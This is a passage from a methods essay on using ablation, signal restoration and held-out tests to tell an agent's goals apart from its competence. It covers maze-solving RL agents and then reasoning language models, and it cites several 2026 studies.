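Undoing an ablation always restores the original behaviour, so it proves little. A better test keeps the units ablated and restores only the signal they are supposed to carry. For instance, the experimenter could copy the signal from a different maze in which the agent chose the dish. If the preference returns to 0.80, the lesion removed that signal rather than merely disturbing later layers.

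Redirection goes further by adding a signal that favours cheese. If the agent then chooses cheese 80% of the time and still reaches 94% of its targets, it must be able to tell the two apart, which rules out confusion. This result also counts against the explanation that the lesion merely released a suppressed tendency, as in Sprague's cats. The same signal should work wherever the cheese is. Otherwise, the experimenter may only have changed where the agent detects cheese, as Mini and colleagues probably did when they changed one activation.

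The network's weights must stay frozen throughout, because restoration by further training can be harder to interpret. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) shows this with agents that acquired disorder-like behaviour through known changes to settings such as the reward. The researchers then continued training with each change either removed or kept. Behaviour caused by distorted rewards went away after they removed the change, but habits and avoidance were more persistent. If a lesioned agent recovered during training, it might have learned a new preference with other units.

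### New mazes and new agents

The experimenter should choose the units on one set of mazes and test them on another. Otherwise a long search, like Plunkett and Bandelow's, might find units that just happen to affect particular mazes. The experimenter should choose the strength of an intervention the same way. Mini and colleagues tried a range of values for their single activation on one maze, chose 5.5, and then used it on others.

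Testing with new objects would also help. Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Brown and Young left some pairs out when they calculated these scores, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of those pairs. If an agent had preferences among many objects, the experimenter could see whether the goal lesion lowered only the dish's score or shrank the differences between all the scores. Smaller differences throughout would suggest that the agent's choices had become noisier rather than that its goal had changed.

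Finally, the experimenter should repeat the whole experiment in separately trained agents, because one network's structure may be an accident. The experimenter should find the units again in each agent rather than ablate the same ones, since unit 40 in one network need not have the same function as unit 40 in another. The conclusion should take every run into account, including those without a double dissociation.

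Suitable agents already exist. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese placed in a different-sized region of the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues studied one closely and found mostly consistent behaviour across the others, but did not repeat their lesions in all of them. Brown and Young's main analysis used 108 agents with different training histories. They found that preferences learned in an early stage of training could persist after a later stage, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. An experimenter therefore needs several agents with the same history, to check that a result isn't an accident of one training run, and agents with different histories, to see how general it is.

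### Networks with known answers

These checks reduce the risk of a mistake but don't show how often the method is wrong. To measure that, researchers could build some networks with a separate goal component and others without one, then have someone who doesn't know which is which run the full experiment on all of them.

To make a network with separate parts, the builders could train one module to choose a target and another to navigate to it. They could then hide the division by rotating the activity between two layers, so that every unit takes part in both jobs. Reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights would keep the agent's behaviour the same. Ablating the right directions should then separate goal from competence, but ablating single units should not.

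To make a network without a goal component, the builders could give an agent one unit for every situation in a fixed set of mazes and have each unit directly produce a move, so that the agent has only habits. A careless experimenter could still get a double dissociation by ablating the units for forks with two targets and then the units for corridors. Choosing the units on half the mazes and testing on the other half would expose the mistake, because those units would do nothing in the new mazes.

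Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the method finds a double dissociation in 16 of 20 networks with separate parts and in 1 of 20 without them. The likelihood ratio would be 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which could replace the guesses in Davies's cartoon brain. But one false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%, which would reduce the ratio to about 3. Estimating the false-alarm rate convincingly would require far more than 20 networks of each kind.

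Existing work provides some of what this experiment needs. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) describes a model of memory whose designers removed known connections one group at a time, in about 12,000 trials. They could compare the effect of each removal with what the removed connections were supposed to do, but the model concerns memory rather than goals.

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) comes closer. Its agents navigate mazes towards a goal that they receive as a list of distances from fixed landmarks:

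φ(g) = [d(a₁, g), d(a₂, g), …, d(a_K, g)]

Here g is the goal, and d(a₁, g) is the number of steps to it from the first landmark. Because this representation is known to be exact, the researchers can add noise in measured amounts. They also designed matching interventions on the agent's information about its own state. The two kinds of intervention resemble planted lesions of known strength, but they damage the agent's inputs rather than parts that formed during training.

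*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) contrasts two designs that could serve as test cases. In one, the goal enters at the start of the network and can mix with everything else. In the other, the network calculates outputs for every possible goal, and the goal only determines which to use. The second design is known to separate goals from competence. The first can't be assumed to entangle them, because training might still put the goal in its own subspace.

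Knowing which setting was changed also doesn't tell researchers which units carry the effect. In the agents with disorder-like behaviour, changing the reward altered the network's internal representations too. On a measure where 1 means identical, the representations of agents with compulsive checking had a similarity of only 0.56 to those of healthy agents.

### What changes for a language model

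The probabilities at the first fork are much less useful for a language model that reasons before it acts. Arghal and colleagues found that by the end of its reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, so they ran the model ten times on each grid and counted its moves. An experimenter could measure preference the same way, but even 100 runs at one fork would leave a standard error of about 0.04 for a preference of 0.80.

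The competence lesion is a bigger problem because it may damage the reasoning that leads to the choice. Measuring the preference before the model starts reasoning would avoid this, but the decision may not exist yet. Arghal and colleagues' best decoder predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing.

It is also harder to find two equally reachable targets. Suppose a model usually chooses a mathematics problem over a translation, and a lesion to its mathematical ability reverses the choice. The model may have lost its preference for mathematics, or it may expect to fail at the problem. Matching the difficulty of the tasks beforehand doesn't help, because the lesion makes the mathematics problem harder.

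One solution is to let the model choose an outcome that it doesn't have to bring about itself. For example, it could name which of two projects should receive some money, and software would make the transfer. The choice takes one word, so it serves as the easy fork. The experimenter would measure competence separately, by scoring the model on assigned tasks. An answer that names neither project would count as a failure to choose, like reaching neither target in a maze.

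But a model may name one outcome and work towards another. The experimenter would also need longer tasks in which the model can use the same skills to pursue either outcome, such as running a simulated business that can fund either project. If a goal lesion changed both the one-word choice and the project the model funded, without reducing the business's profits, that would be much stronger evidence than a changed answer alone.
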